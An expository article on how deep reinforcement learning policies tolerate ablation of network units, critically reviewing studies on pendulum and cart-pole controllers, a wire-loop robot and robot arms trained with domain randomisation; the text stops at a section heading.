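# How well deep reinforcement learning policies withstand the loss of network units

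## What it means to remove units from a policy network

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task from numerical rewards. The agent observes its environment (a video game screen, say, or the joint angles of a robot arm), picks an action, and then receives a reward and a new observation. The rule that maps observations to actions is the policy. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and nobody specifies what its individual parts should do. One way to learn what they do is to switch some of them off in a trained agent and see how it behaves. This also measures how much damage the agent can withstand, which matters to anyone who wants to shrink a network, run it on unreliable hardware or explain its decisions.

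Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. The sum over one episode (one game, or one attempt at a task) is called the return. Training algorithms usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t with γ slightly below 1, but a test score is normally the undiscounted sum.

Many agents also learn a value function, which predicts the future return from a given state. The policy is then called the actor and the value function the critic, because the critic's predictions steady the signal that trains the actor. The two can share a single network with two sets of outputs, as Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues explain in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019). After training, the agent uses only the actor to choose actions, so removing a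 unit that feeds only the critic does not change the agent's behaviour, however useful that unit was during training.

The networks consist of layers of units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a simple function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. With weights of 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.3, inputs of 2 and 1 give a total of 0.3, so the unit outputs 0.3. If the second input rises to 2, the total falls to −0.7 and the unit outputs zero. Some units, called dead units, have a negative total for every input the network receives. They always output zero, so setting them to zero changes nothing. They also receive no training signal, so ordinary training cannot revive them, as Norton explains in *Why Units Die in the Layer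 After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026).

Networks that process images usually begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of outputs called a channel or feature map. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) count each feature map as one unit, so "unit" means a single neuron in a fully connected layer and an entire feature map in a convolutional layer.

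### The ablation procedure

Ablating a unit, as Morcos and colleagues use the term, means clamping its activation at a fixed value so that it no longer depends on the input. The trained weights do not change. Pruning, by contrast, permanently deletes weights or units, and further training usually follows.

1. Choose the units. The experimenter may take them one at a time, in blocks, at random, or by a rule such as "every unit whose average activation exceeds 0.01".
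2. Choose the replacement value, and hold the units at that value for the whole episode.
3. Run episodes with the damaged network, letting it choose every action.
4. Compare the return with that of the intact agent under the same conditions.

In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) removed adjacent units in blocks. In a layer of 300 units, a 5% block holds 15 units. They slid the block along the layer 10 units at a time, which gave 29 separate ablations, and repeated this with block sizes up to 90% of the layer.

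The effect of removing a unit depends on the value that replaces its output. Suppose the output always lies between 4.9 and 5.1. It carries almost no information, but the next layer's biases have adjusted to an input near 5, so changing it to zero may leave units in that layer permanently on or off. Setting the output to its average of 5 removes the information without shifting the next layer's input. Dai and colleagues recommend the average for this reason when testing whether an agent uses its recurrent memory. Zero remains the common choice for ordinary units. In the image classifiers that Morcos and colleagues tested, however, the average did more damage than zero. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the two as different doses of one intervention.

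Comparing returns requires a floor as well as a ceiling. Scores in the Atari game Pong run from −21 to +21, so an agent that drops from +18 to 0 has kept a good deal of its skill. A normalised return makes this visible:

normalised return = (ablated return − floor) / (intact return − floor)

With −21 as the floor, that agent scores 21/39, or 0.54. Meyes and colleagues set the floor at the lowest return in each environment, though the return from random play is another natural choice.

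Chance also complicates the measurement. If an agent succeeds in about 90% of episodes, a test of 100 independent episodes has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so it cannot reliably detect a unit whose removal lowers the success rate by one point. Dai and colleagues reduced this noise by testing every version of their robot-arm agents on the same grid of targets to reach.

### Redundancy and unused capacity

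Removing units often hardly changes the return. Meyes and colleagues offer two explanations. The missing units may have contributed nothing (unused capacity), or other units may carry the same information (redundancy). An engineer can delete unused units without reducing the safety margin, but deleting redundant ones leaves fewer backups if other units are lost.

Suppose a Pong agent has two units, A and B, that both encode the height of the ball, and a third unit, C, that does nothing. The agent still plays well after losing any one of these units. It fails only if it loses both A and B. For the general case, let R(S) be the return after ablating a set of units S.

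- A unit is unused if adding it to S never changes R(S), whatever S contains.
- A unit is redundant if removing it from the intact network costs nothing, but removing it after some other set S has gone lowers the return.

A one-at-a-time test examines only the case where S is empty, and there the two definitions give the same answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares the redundant case to an OR gate, a logic circuit in which either input is enough. One network can contain both kinds of unit. In the image classifier of *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), some units were unimportant, while several others held the same features as each other. A third possibility that leaves the return intact is compensation, in which later parts of the network change their output in a way that offsets the loss, without any retraining.

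Removing several units together can do more damage than removing each one separately would suggest. *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* (Towlson and Barabási, 2019) recounts experiments showing that the worm *C. elegans* can still crawl backwards after losing either of two classes of neuron, AVA or AVD, but not after losing both. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a similar effect in the language model GPT-2 small, where removing eleven components together did almost twice as much damage as the sum of the eleven separate removals.

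Testing combinations would settle the question, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. Towlson and Barabási worked with a wiring diagram of 279 neurons, which has 38,781 pairs and 3,580,779 triplets. They could check them all because they analysed the diagram mathematically, and they predicted 57 pairs that matter only jointly. Testing a policy network requires the agent to play episodes. A layer of just 64 units has 2,016 pairs, so testing each pair for 100 episodes would take about 200,000 episodes, and the layer has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible subsets. Experimenters therefore test only a sample of combinations. They remove blocks or random sets of units, or use Shapley values, which average a unit's effect over many combinations.

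Recording which units are active is easier than removing them, but it doesn't show whether the policy depends on them. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) silenced the active units of Atari agents and found that most agents fell to random play. Some agents trained on the game Freeway did not, and Norton calls their active units "vestigial".

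### Cumulative ablation curves

A cumulative ablation curve plots performance against the share of units removed. It starts at the intact network's score and ends at chance level, when nothing in the layer responds to the input. Since the result depends on the order in which units are removed, Morcos and colleagues averaged it over 10 random orders. They also used the area under the curve as a single measure of robustness.

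A simplified model shows what the shape can reveal. Suppose a policy needs m pieces of information, each held in full by k units, and fails if it loses any one of them. If an experimenter removes a fraction f of a large layer at random, the chance that all copies of one piece disappear is about f^k, so the policy survives with probability

(1 − f^k)^m

If m = 3 and an experimenter removes half the layer, the policy survives 12.5% of the time with one copy of each piece, 42% with two copies, and 82% with four. Redundancy therefore raises the curve of survival rate against the share of units removed. Idle units do not appear in the formula, so adding them increases the number of units an experimenter can remove but does not change this curve.

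Even so, a high curve does not prove redundancy. A task that needs only one piece of information, stored once (m = 1, k = 1), has a survival rate of 50% at the same point, compared with 42% for a task that needs three pieces, each stored twice. Real networks also spread information in graded amounts over many units instead of keeping separate copies. And if the experimenter tests units one at a time and then removes the least important first, idle units and spare copies both go early, so the curve starts flat in either case.

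### Why agents differ from classifiers

An agent's action helps determine what it observes next, whereas an image classifier's label has no effect on the next picture it receives. One wrong move can therefore lead the agent to situations that never came up in training, where further wrong moves are likely.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper bound on the mistakes made by a program that imitates an expert. If the program errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, it may make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. The bound grows with the square of T because an error at any step can lead to errors at all the remaining steps. The same argument applies to ablation, with the intact agent as the expert and the damaged agent as the imitator. For an episode of 1,000 steps and an ε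 of 0.1%, the bound is 1,000 mistakes, so it does not rule out an error at every step.

Suppose an ablation adds a 0.1% chance of a fatal error at every step, independently of the other steps. About 37% of 1,000-step episodes would avoid a fatal error (0.999^1000), compared with about 90% of 100-step episodes and fewer than one in 20,000 of those lasting 10,000 steps. A classifier with the same additional error rate would lose 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, which few people would notice.

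*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this formula is only a baseline, because agents can recover and errors can depend on one another. If all the errors occur in one rare situation, most episodes are unaffected. In the analysis by Ross and colleagues, the total cost grows in proportion to T instead of T² if the agent can return to familiar states within a few steps and the error rate is measured in the states the agent itself visits. The action also hardly matters at some moments, such as when the ball in Pong is travelling towards the opponent.

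The type of action also affects how much a policy's errors can grow. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that for some control problems with continuous actions, such as motor forces, any smooth, deterministic imitator has a larger error in operation than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With discrete actions, such as joystick moves, the growth is at most polynomial. These are worst cases, but they are a reason not to assume that a pendulum controller and an Atari player will tolerate damage equally well.

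### Stored inputs and whole episodes

An experimenter can measure the effect of an ablation by feeding the damaged network a stored set of observations and counting how often its chosen action changes, or by letting it act for whole episodes and recording the return. Researchers on self-driving cars call these methods open-loop and closed-loop evaluation, and have long found that their results can disagree. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes Codevilla and colleagues' comparison of 45 driving models, in which mean squared error on stored data correlated only weakly (0.39) with success at driving. Three other error measures correlated more strongly, at above 0.6. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), the model with fewer errors on 10,000 stored examples was by far the worse driver. *LaWanle* (2026) still lists driving benchmarks on which the two methods rank models differently.

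*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) identifies one reason a policy can respond differently to an error on stored states than when it controls the robot. It studied policies that had learned from human demonstrations to control simulated robot arms, on two tasks with two seeds per configuration. On stored states, the policies partly discounted an error in the reading of an object's position because the human-guided arm was already heading for the right place. All 15 policies that passed the study's preset checks discounted the error less when they moved the arm themselves, because its position then reflected their own mistaken aim.

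None of these studies removed units, but their lesson applies directly to unit removal. Testing a network on stored inputs takes little compute and is suited to finding which units influence a particular decision, but it cannot establish that the agent still performs its task.

### What "generalise" can mean

An ablation result from one agent might hold, or fail to hold, in at least six directions.

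- Across seeds. The seed is the random number that fixes a training run's starting weights and chance events. Two seeds give two different networks, and unit 17 in one has no counterpart in the other, so only summary findings can carry over, such as the share of units an agent can lose. Three Pong agents that Norton trained by one recipe ended with 5, 7 and 11 active units out of 64.
- Across tasks. Keeping a pole upright may need far less information than swinging it up.
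- Across architectures, meaning the number and width of layers, the use of convolution, and the presence of memory.
- Across training algorithms and the details of their set-up. Norton first took the number of live units as a measure of a game's complexity, then withdrew the conclusion after subtracting the average screen from the input raised the number in Pong from between 3 and 6 to between 59 and 63.
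- Across ablation methods: single units or groups, zero or the average, random or chosen order.
- Across the states tested. A unit that matters only after an unusual bounce of the ball will look unused if no test episode contains one. Dai and colleagues ran their ablations both with clean camera images and with added noise for this kind of reason.

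## Pendulum and cart-pole controllers with blocks of units silenced

### A wire-loop robot

In the wire-loop game, a player moves a metal loop along a bent wire without letting the two touch. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, trained a robot to play it from images and then removed parts of its policy network. The network's outputs set how far the robot moved the loop forward and sideways and how far it turned it. They trained five agents from scratch. In each, they divided the 200 units of the last hidden layer into ten groups of neighbouring units and silenced one group at a time.

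Lillian and colleagues tested the damaged networks on 24 images of wire rather than letting them steer the robot. They recorded how each ablation changed the network's outputs for sideways movement and rotation, which gave a list of 48 numbers for each of the 50 ablations. A clustering algorithm grouped these lists best into six clusters, each containing ablations from at least four of the five agents. The researchers concluded that training had produced regions with similar functions each time, much as brains have specialised areas.

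The evidence for that is weak. The clusters had a silhouette score of 0.309, on a scale from −1 to 1 where compact, well-separated clusters score close to 1. The clusters also have a simpler possible explanation. The silenced layer feeds directly into the outputs, and its ReLU units never output a negative number, so silencing a group whose weights mostly favour "left" moves the output to the right for almost any image. Lillian and colleagues observed that each ablation shifted the output in one direction, whatever the image showed. Ten arbitrary groups in any trained network would probably include some that push the output left, some that push it right and some that barely affect it, so similar groups would appear in all five agents even if no region had specialised. Lillian and colleagues concede that the division into groups might be arbitrary.

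These agents had also been trained with dropout, which set a random 20% of activations to zero at each step. Silencing a tenth of one layer after training removed less of the network than dropout had.

### Training by deep deterministic policy gradient

Meyes and colleagues used the same training algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in their 2020 study, but this time they let the damaged agents play whole episodes. DDPG trains an actor and a critic together. The actor is deterministic, meaning that it outputs a single action for each observation, such as a force of 0.4, instead of a set of probabilities. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the discounted return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Training repeats three steps.

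1. The actor picks an action, and the algorithm adds random noise to it so that the agent tries alternatives. The agent stores the state, the action, the reward r and the next state s′.
2. The algorithm draws a batch of stored steps and moves the critic's estimate Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, μ(s′)), where μ(s′) is the action the actor would choose in the next state.
3. It then changes the actor's weights θ in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. That direction is the average over the batch of ∇ₐQ(s, a) × ∇_θ μ(s), with a set to μ(s).

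If, for example, the critic's estimate would rise with an increase in force from 0.4 to 0.5, the third step adjusts the actor's weights so that it pushes slightly harder in similar states. The procedure does not favour actors that tolerate damage, and Meyes and colleagues do not mention dropout.

Actors of this kind usually end in a tanh function, which keeps the action within fixed limits. The pendulum and cart-pole swing-up agents in *Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) are examples. The function can hide damage. If an ablation reduces the tanh's input from 3 to 2, the force falls by only 3%, because both outputs are close to the limit. The same proportional loss from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces the force by almost a third.

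### Three tasks and a sliding window

Meyes and colleagues trained one agent on each of three simulated tasks, for 800,000 time steps apiece.

- In pendulum swing-up, a motor at a fixed pivot must swing a hanging pendulum upright and hold it there. There is no cart.
- In cart-pole balance, a cart on a rail moves left and right to keep a hinged pole from falling. The pole starts close to upright.
- In cart-pole swing-up, the pole starts at the bottom, and the cart must swing it up and then balance it.

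Each actor had a first hidden layer of 400 units and a second of 300, both with ReLU and layer normalisation (a step that rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread). The intact agents scored 886.4 on cart-pole swing-up, −275.87 on pendulum swing-up and 1,000 on balance. The pendulum task gives only penalties, so its score cannot exceed zero, while balance gives one point per step, up to a maximum of 1,000. Because these scales differ, Meyes and colleagues compared normalised returns.

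They set the units in each sliding block to zero and used 13 block sizes, from 5% to 90% of a layer. With steps of 10 units, the number of positions for a block of w units in a layer of N units is

⌊(N − w) / 10⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. A 5% block in the 300-unit layer has 29 positions, as reported. A 30% block in the 400-unit layer also has 29. But the paper gives the same figure for 5% blocks in the 400-unit layer, which should have 39 positions, and for 30% blocks in the 300-unit layer, which should have 22. Either some positions are missing or the text repeats one number where it does not apply. The main pattern would survive either mistake, though nobody should calculate an exact share of harmful ablations from these counts.

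The overlap between blocks matters more, because a 90% block in the larger layer has only five positions, and all five remove the same 320 units. Testing the largest blocks is therefore close to repeating a single ablation with small changes.

### Which losses the agents survived

| Task | Intact return | Effect of silencing layer 1 (400 units) | Effect of silencing layer 2 (300 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
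| Cart-pole swing-up | 886.4 | Slow, steady decline | Sharp drop after small losses |
| Pendulum swing-up | −275.87 | Slow, steady decline | Little change up to a third of the layer |
| Cart-pole balance | 1,000 | Generally no change up to half the layer | Sharp drop after small losses |

The balancing agent generally still earned a full score after losing 200 of its 400 first-layer units. It was far less tolerant of losses in the second layer, where silencing nearly any block of 30% of the units seriously hurt performance on both cart tasks. By contrast, many second-layer blocks of the same size could be silenced in the pendulum agent without lowering its return, which sometimes even rose.

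An average can conceal how much the effect of silencing 5% of the units depends on which ones are silenced. In the first layer of the cart-pole swing-up agent, silencing most 20-unit blocks left the return close to normal, but silencing units 100 to 119, or units 270 to 289, made the agent fail. The overlap between blocks helps narrow down the cause. Every unit except those at the edges belongs to two blocks, so if the loss of a single indispensable unit were responsible, silencing one of the neighbouring blocks should also make the agent fail. If the agent still works when each neighbouring block is silenced, the damage must come from losing several units together.

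The harmless ablations may have silenced unused units or redundant ones, and silencing units in blocks cannot distinguish between the two. A full score on the balancing task may also hide some damage, because the agent earns the same point per step whether the pole stands still or wobbles.

### Ablations that raised the return

In both swing-up tasks, some damaged agents scored higher than the intact one. Meyes and colleagues propose that some units compete with each other, and that removing one side ends the competition. They cite similar observations in image classifiers, including their own in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*.

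Competition is a possible explanation, but an agent that has not reached its best performance can also improve for simpler reasons. For example, if the policy pushes slightly too hard, removing some of the units that add to the push will help. The pendulum agent probably had room to improve. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach towards Pendulum Swing-up Problem based on TF-Agents* (2021), an agent trained with DDPG on the same task levelled off at an average return of about −140, roughly half the penalty in Meyes and colleagues' baseline of −275.87. The size of the gap is uncertain because the baseline is apparently a single score rather than an average.

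Chance could produce gains too. The standard pendulum task starts each episode at a random angle, and an episode that begins near the top scores much higher than one that begins at the bottom. Meyes and colleagues report recording one episode per ablation but do not say whether all the episodes started the same way. If the starts differed, an ablation with no effect would beat the baseline about half the time. Since every ablation was compared with the same baseline, one unlucky baseline episode would make many harmless ablations look like improvements. Rerunning the apparently beneficial ablations on new episodes, and running the intact agent from the same starting positions, would show whether the gains are real.

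There were no gains to find in the balance task, because its intact agent already had the maximum score.

### Does layer 1 hold the swing-up and layer 2 the cart?

In the table, damage to layer 1 hurts performance on the two tasks that involve a swing-up, and damage to layer 2 hurts performance on the two that involve a cart. From this, Meyes and colleagues infer that the first layer represents how to swing the pole up and the second how to control the cart.

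The inference rests on comparing three networks, and only one agent learned each task, so the differences could come from the seed. The tasks also differ in more than the swing-up and the cart. The task without a cart came from a different software package than the other two and is the only one scored by penalties. The task without a swing-up is the only one in which the pole can stay near upright throughout, so its agent encounters a much narrower range of states.

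Two of the paper's own examples count against the claim that the layers specialise. Both come from the cart-pole swing-up agent, which has to swing the pole up and then balance it. With part of layer 1 silenced, the agent still swung the pole up, held it briefly, dropped it and tried again. With part of layer 2 silenced, it also swung the pole up and balanced it briefly, then let it fall and spin. If layer 1 controlled the swing-up, the first agent should have failed earlier. Two examples cannot rule out specialisation, but both failures came at the same stage of the task.

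The order of units in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with all their weights leaves the network's calculations unchanged. Unit 100 has no more in common with unit 101 than with unit 350, so a block of neighbouring units is in effect an arbitrary sample. The experiment can therefore compare one layer with another, but it can't locate functions within a layer.

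#### Simpler explanations for the pattern

Layer 1 of the balancing agent receives only a few numbers describing the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation. When the pole is near upright, a suitable weighted sum of those numbers is enough to balance it. Four hundred units can represent them with much redundancy, so any 200 remaining units may well be enough. A swing-up needs different responses at different stages of the movement and probably uses more of the layer.

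When the pole is upright and needs almost no force, the second-layer units that push the cart left nearly cancel those that push it right. Silencing a block of units upsets this balance and adds a roughly constant push, as in the wire-loop robot. A pendulum on a fixed pivot can settle at a slight lean and lose few points, but a cart can drift along its rail until it reaches the end. If this explanation is right, the cart tasks are fragile because carts can drift, whether or not layer 2 specialises in controlling them. Setting the silenced units to their average instead of zero would test this directly, because it would remove most of the constant push. Nobody appears to have done this with these agents.

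Layer normalisation complicates the comparison further. It subtracts the layer's mean from each unit's total and divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. In a layer with totals of 4, 2, 0 and −2, the normalised values are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 before scaling. Setting the 4 to zero before normalisation raises the second unit's value from 0.45 to 1.41, although its own total is still 2. Meyes and colleagues do not specify whether they silenced units before or after normalisation.

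Even if they did so afterwards, losing units would affect the two layers differently. Suppose that losing part of layer 1 halves every total in layer 2. The normalisation in layer 2 divides by a standard deviation that has also halved, which restores the original values. Actors of this kind normally have no such step between layer 2 and the output, so losing units in layer 2 changes the force directly. This may partly explain why layer 1 tolerated more damage in the balance task.

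#### What a better test looks like

A stronger test would use one network that performs several tasks and look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs task A but spares task B, and damage to another part does the opposite. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) applied such tests to recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. In networks whose units used the softplus function, a smooth relative of ReLU, silencing individual units revealed separate parts. In networks with tanh units, separate parts appeared only when the test removed combinations of activity spread over many units. Unit ablation can therefore miss specialisation as well as suggest it where there is none.

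Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues came closer to this standard in *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019), with an agent trained by reward. Their simulated rat used one network for four tasks, one of which was to touch a ball twice, 800 milliseconds apart. The network had a "core" module followed by a "policy" module. They examined two seeds and held selected units at their average activity between the two touches. Silencing 64 units in the last policy layer disrupted a spinning jump that one of the agents used to reach the ball. Silencing core units left the jump intact, though the rat sometimes missed the ball.

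This comparison has the advantage of staying within one network, but the designers built much of the division into that network. The critic's training signal shaped the core, and the signal that trained the actions stopped at the policy module. In the DDPG actors of Meyes and colleagues, one signal trained both layers, so there is less reason to expect a clean division.

A unit's location has a clearer meaning when the designer fixes the wiring. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) describes a simulated rat with a largely fixed circuit modelled on known types of nerve cell. Silencing the V0v and V0d types changed the rat's trot into a bounding gait, as it does in mice, while silencing V3f and V3a left the trot intact. Each type has a known place in the circuit before training begins, unlike the units in an ordinary fully connected layer.

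### Correlations and activation paths

Meyes and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each surviving unit's activation and the actor's output over an episode. In cart-pole swing-up, high returns were associated with correlations that varied little between units, which they took as a sign that a robust policy spreads the work across its units. They likened this to Morcos and colleagues' finding that image classifiers that memorise their training data depend more on highly selective units. In pendulum swing-up, by contrast, higher returns were associated with stronger and more varied correlations.

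Both results are hard to interpret because a failing agent visits different states from a working one. When the pole is spinning, the surviving units receive different inputs, so their correlations with the action will change even if they work exactly as before. An unusual pattern can therefore be a symptom of failure rather than its cause. Feeding the intact and damaged networks the same recorded states would separate the effects of the damage from those of visiting different states.

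They then compressed the activity of a whole layer at each time step into a point on a two-dimensional map. For the intact cart-pole swing-up agent, the points traced a path through the swing-up and the catch, then alternated between two branches as the cart moved left and right to balance the pole. The points for failing agents left this path. The two branches surprised Meyes and colleagues because the states looked almost identical. They suggested that the network's response to a state might depend on when the state occurs. But the actor they describe has no memory, so the same observation must produce the same activations. Small differences between observations, such as the direction in which the pole is falling, are a more likely explanation.

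### Later tests in continuous control

Meyes and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to other networks and tasks. No one appears to have published a replication, either on the same three tasks or with the same procedure on other tasks. But a few later studies remove units from controllers with continuous actions and confirm that tolerance to this loss varies a good deal.

Mallik and Ching (2025), in *Episodically adapted network-based controllers*, silenced part of a small linear controller while it was still learning. The controller could move a point mass to a target after losing 80% of its units, but could stabilise a pendulum on a cart only after losing 20% or less. The point-mass controller had ten units, so an 80% loss left two, the minimum needed to push a mass in every direction across a plane, and it failed with only one. The cart needs force along only one line, so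 a lack of force directions cannot explain its lower tolerance. Mallik and Ching suggest that the disturbance carries the pendulum too far from upright for the controller's linear approximation to hold. Because their controller kept adapting after the damage, these figures are not directly comparable with those for a frozen policy.

Very small networks have fewer units they can lose without harm. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) removed units one at a time from a layer of eight in one lane-following controller, which seems to have learned from example driving rather than from reward. Removing any one of three units left performance at 0.97 or above, where 1 is perfect. Removing any one of the other five reduced it to between 0.03 and 0.29. Two of the three expendable units mainly tracked the car's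 speed, which the controller did not need for staying in its lane.

Rush, Heckman and colleagues ran the closest later experiment on a reward-trained agent in *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* (2024). They trained a simulated four-legged robot with proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The robot's network included a recurrent layer of 128 units, which carry information from one time step to the next. When they held all the recurrent units at their average values, the robot still walked, at 1.6 metres per second instead of the commanded 2.0. In their earlier study, *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (2023), they had set the recurrent state to zero, and the less stable agents kept walking.

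A sideways push gave a very different result. The intact robot almost always recovered from a brief force of 3.5 times its body weight when the force struck just as two diagonally opposite feet landed, but it recovered in only 54% of trials averaged over all points in the stride. Rush and colleagues timed the pushes to that landing in their ablation tests. They silenced random sets of recurrent units and noted which were silenced most often when the robot fell. This pointed to seven units in the layer's long-term memory. Silencing those seven cut the recovery rate from 100% to 3%, whereas nearly all 128 units had to be silenced at random to bring it that low. The ablation results come from one trained policy, so it is unclear whether a policy trained from another seed would also depend on so few units to recover.

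An agent can thus seem to have plenty of spare units until something disturbs it. Meyes and colleagues' balancing agent kept its full score with half of layer 1 silenced, but they did not push the cart or the pole. The agent may still have become worse at recovering from a push.

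## Robot arms trained with and without randomised visuals

A robot that learns in simulation must cope with real lighting, unfamiliar colours and a noisy camera when it is deployed. Domain randomisation prepares it by changing the simulator at random during training, so that the policy cannot rely on one appearance. Dai and colleagues asked whether this also makes the network more redundant. A policy that must find its target against thousands of backgrounds might learn several ways of detecting it, and its performance would then drop less if one of them stopped working. Morcos and colleagues had already linked better generalisation in image classifiers to less reliance on single units.

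### Two arms, eight settings, forty agents

Dai and colleagues used two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco. The agents had to bring the robot's hand within 10 cm of a target, which they could find only through a 64 × 64 pixel colour camera.

| | Fetch | Jaco |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy controls | Position of the hand, in three directions | Speed of six joints |
| Where targets appear | A table area of 21 × 31 cm | A cube with 40 cm sides |
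| Full test grid | 80 targets | 250 targets |
| Targets used in ablation tests | 80 | 125, in a single plane |

Dai and colleagues trained 40 agents, with five seeds in each of eight settings. The settings covered every combination of two robots, with or without randomised visuals, and with or without readings of the arm's position and movement. Agents without these readings had to locate the arm by sight. Randomisation changed the colours and textures of every surface except the target at each time step, but left the physics the same.

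All the agents had the same kind of network. The image passed through two convolutional layers and then a fully connected layer, which also took in any arm readings. The output then went to a recurrent layer, a long short-term memory (LSTM). A final layer produced both the critic's value and the scores for the possible actions. The policy chose one of five levels for each direction or joint, and in tests it always took the level with the highest score. This can hide damage, because an ablation that changes the scores does not change the action at that step unless a different level then scores highest.

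Dai and colleagues trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The algorithm compares each action's result with the critic's prediction, and the difference is the advantage A. It then adjusts the weights to increase the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.9, 1.1) × A)

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps that ratio between 0.9 and 1.1. If an action with a probability of 0.20 turned out better than expected, the objective rewards an increase to 0.22 but nothing beyond that.

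The agents earned a reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, so their average return in a test is the share of targets they reached. Nearly all of them reached almost every target under their training conditions, but their results differed more when the camera image was noisy. Among Jaco agents with arm readings, those trained on ordinary visuals reached 48% of targets under noise, and those trained on randomised visuals reached 90%. This robustness to noise did not carry over to dimmer lighting, under which the agents trained on ordinary visuals reached 59% of targets and those trained on randomised visuals reached 44%.

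### Silencing one channel at a time

For the ablation test, Dai and colleagues used the best of the five seeds in each setting, so the results come from eight agents. They set the channels in the two convolutional layers to zero one at a time and tested the agent on clean and noisy images.

Losing channels barely affected the Fetch agents. The 2019 version of the paper reported one exception, a first-layer channel whose loss raised the failure rate to 40%, but the 2020 revision does not mention it. The effects on the Jaco agents varied. A few channels in their first layer mattered a great deal, while losses in the second layer had a narrower range of effects.

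Dai and colleagues attribute the difference between the robots to the harder Jaco task, and the geometry of the tasks supports this explanation. A hand held at the centre of the Fetch target area is within 10 cm of about 48% of that area, so a damaged policy can miss by several centimetres and still succeed. The same 10 cm covers only 6.5% of the Jaco cube's volume. The Fetch result may therefore reflect a lenient success criterion as much as a robust network.

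How active a channel looked was a poor guide to how much it mattered. One channel looked nearly dead, yet zeroing it cut success from 81% to 72%, or 11 more misses on a grid of 125 targets. Pruning the channels that looked inactive would therefore have made this network worse. A channel with weak activity can still have a large influence if later layers multiply it by large weights, or if it becomes active only for a few positions of the arm or target.

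Some ablations raised the success rate, as in the swing-up agents of Meyes and colleagues. This happened only where the intact agent performed below its best because the test images differed from its training images. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents had overfitted to their training conditions. A channel that helps with the training images may respond to noise as if it were a target, in which case the agent does better without that channel.

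### Why the redundancy hypothesis failed

The 2019 version concluded that randomisation had made the representations more redundant. With noisy images, the randomised agents did better after losing a channel than the ordinary agents did, including in the worst cases. Dai and colleagues withdrew this conclusion in the 2020 revision. The randomised agents already did better under noise before any channels were removed, and their success rates varied no less than the ordinary agents' when channels were lost.

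Suppose an ordinary agent reaches 48% of targets under noise and a randomised agent reaches 90%, and the most damaging ablation lowers both rates by 10 percentage points. The randomised agent would then reach 80% and the ordinary agent 38%, but neither would be more robust to the ablation.

Subtracting each agent's intact score does not make the comparison entirely fair, because the same damage can lower the score by different amounts depending on the initial success rate. An ablation that halves the odds of success lowers a rate of 50% to 33%, a rate of 90% to 82%, and a rate of 99% to 98%. This may be why Dai and colleagues found that variability was mainly associated with low performance. The same effect should have favoured the randomised agents under noise, since they started higher, yet the revision still found no support for extra redundancy. A fairer test would adjust the noise for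 each agent until both reached the same share of targets before removing channels.

Another bias could have worked against the randomised agents. Their second-layer filters had larger weights, which give larger outputs for the same input. Setting a channel to zero may therefore have been a bigger disturbance than in an ordinary agent, which could make a redundant network look fragile. Replacing each channel with its average output would reduce this problem.

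#### The limits of single-channel tests on one seed

Single-channel ablation can reveal that a network has no complete backup for a channel, as with the few first-layer channels that mattered greatly to Jaco agents. Like any one-at-a-time test, it can't confirm redundancy. If the randomised agents' performance had varied less under ablation, the reason might have been more idle channels rather than more backups. The channel tests also left out the fully connected layer and the LSTM, where backups could exist even if the convolutional layers had none.

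Using one seed per setting is a more serious limitation. Each randomised agent has one ordinary counterpart with the same robot and inputs, which gives four comparisons. Even if randomisation had no effect, all four differences would be in the same direction one time in eight. Picking the best seed adds uncertainty, because the best agent may not be typical. Jaco agents trained on randomised visuals without arm readings reached 65% of targets on average with ordinary visuals, and the one chosen for ablation did considerably better.

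Testing the other 32 agents would have taken little compute. Test episodes stop after 20 time steps, so one pass through the 125 Jaco targets takes at most 2,500, compared with about 20 million for a full training run. Results from five seeds per setting would have shown whether the differences between randomised and ordinary agents exceeded the differences between seeds. The peer-reviewed version by Dai and colleagues appeared in *Neurocomputing* in 2022.

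#### Ignoring the background instead of storing copies

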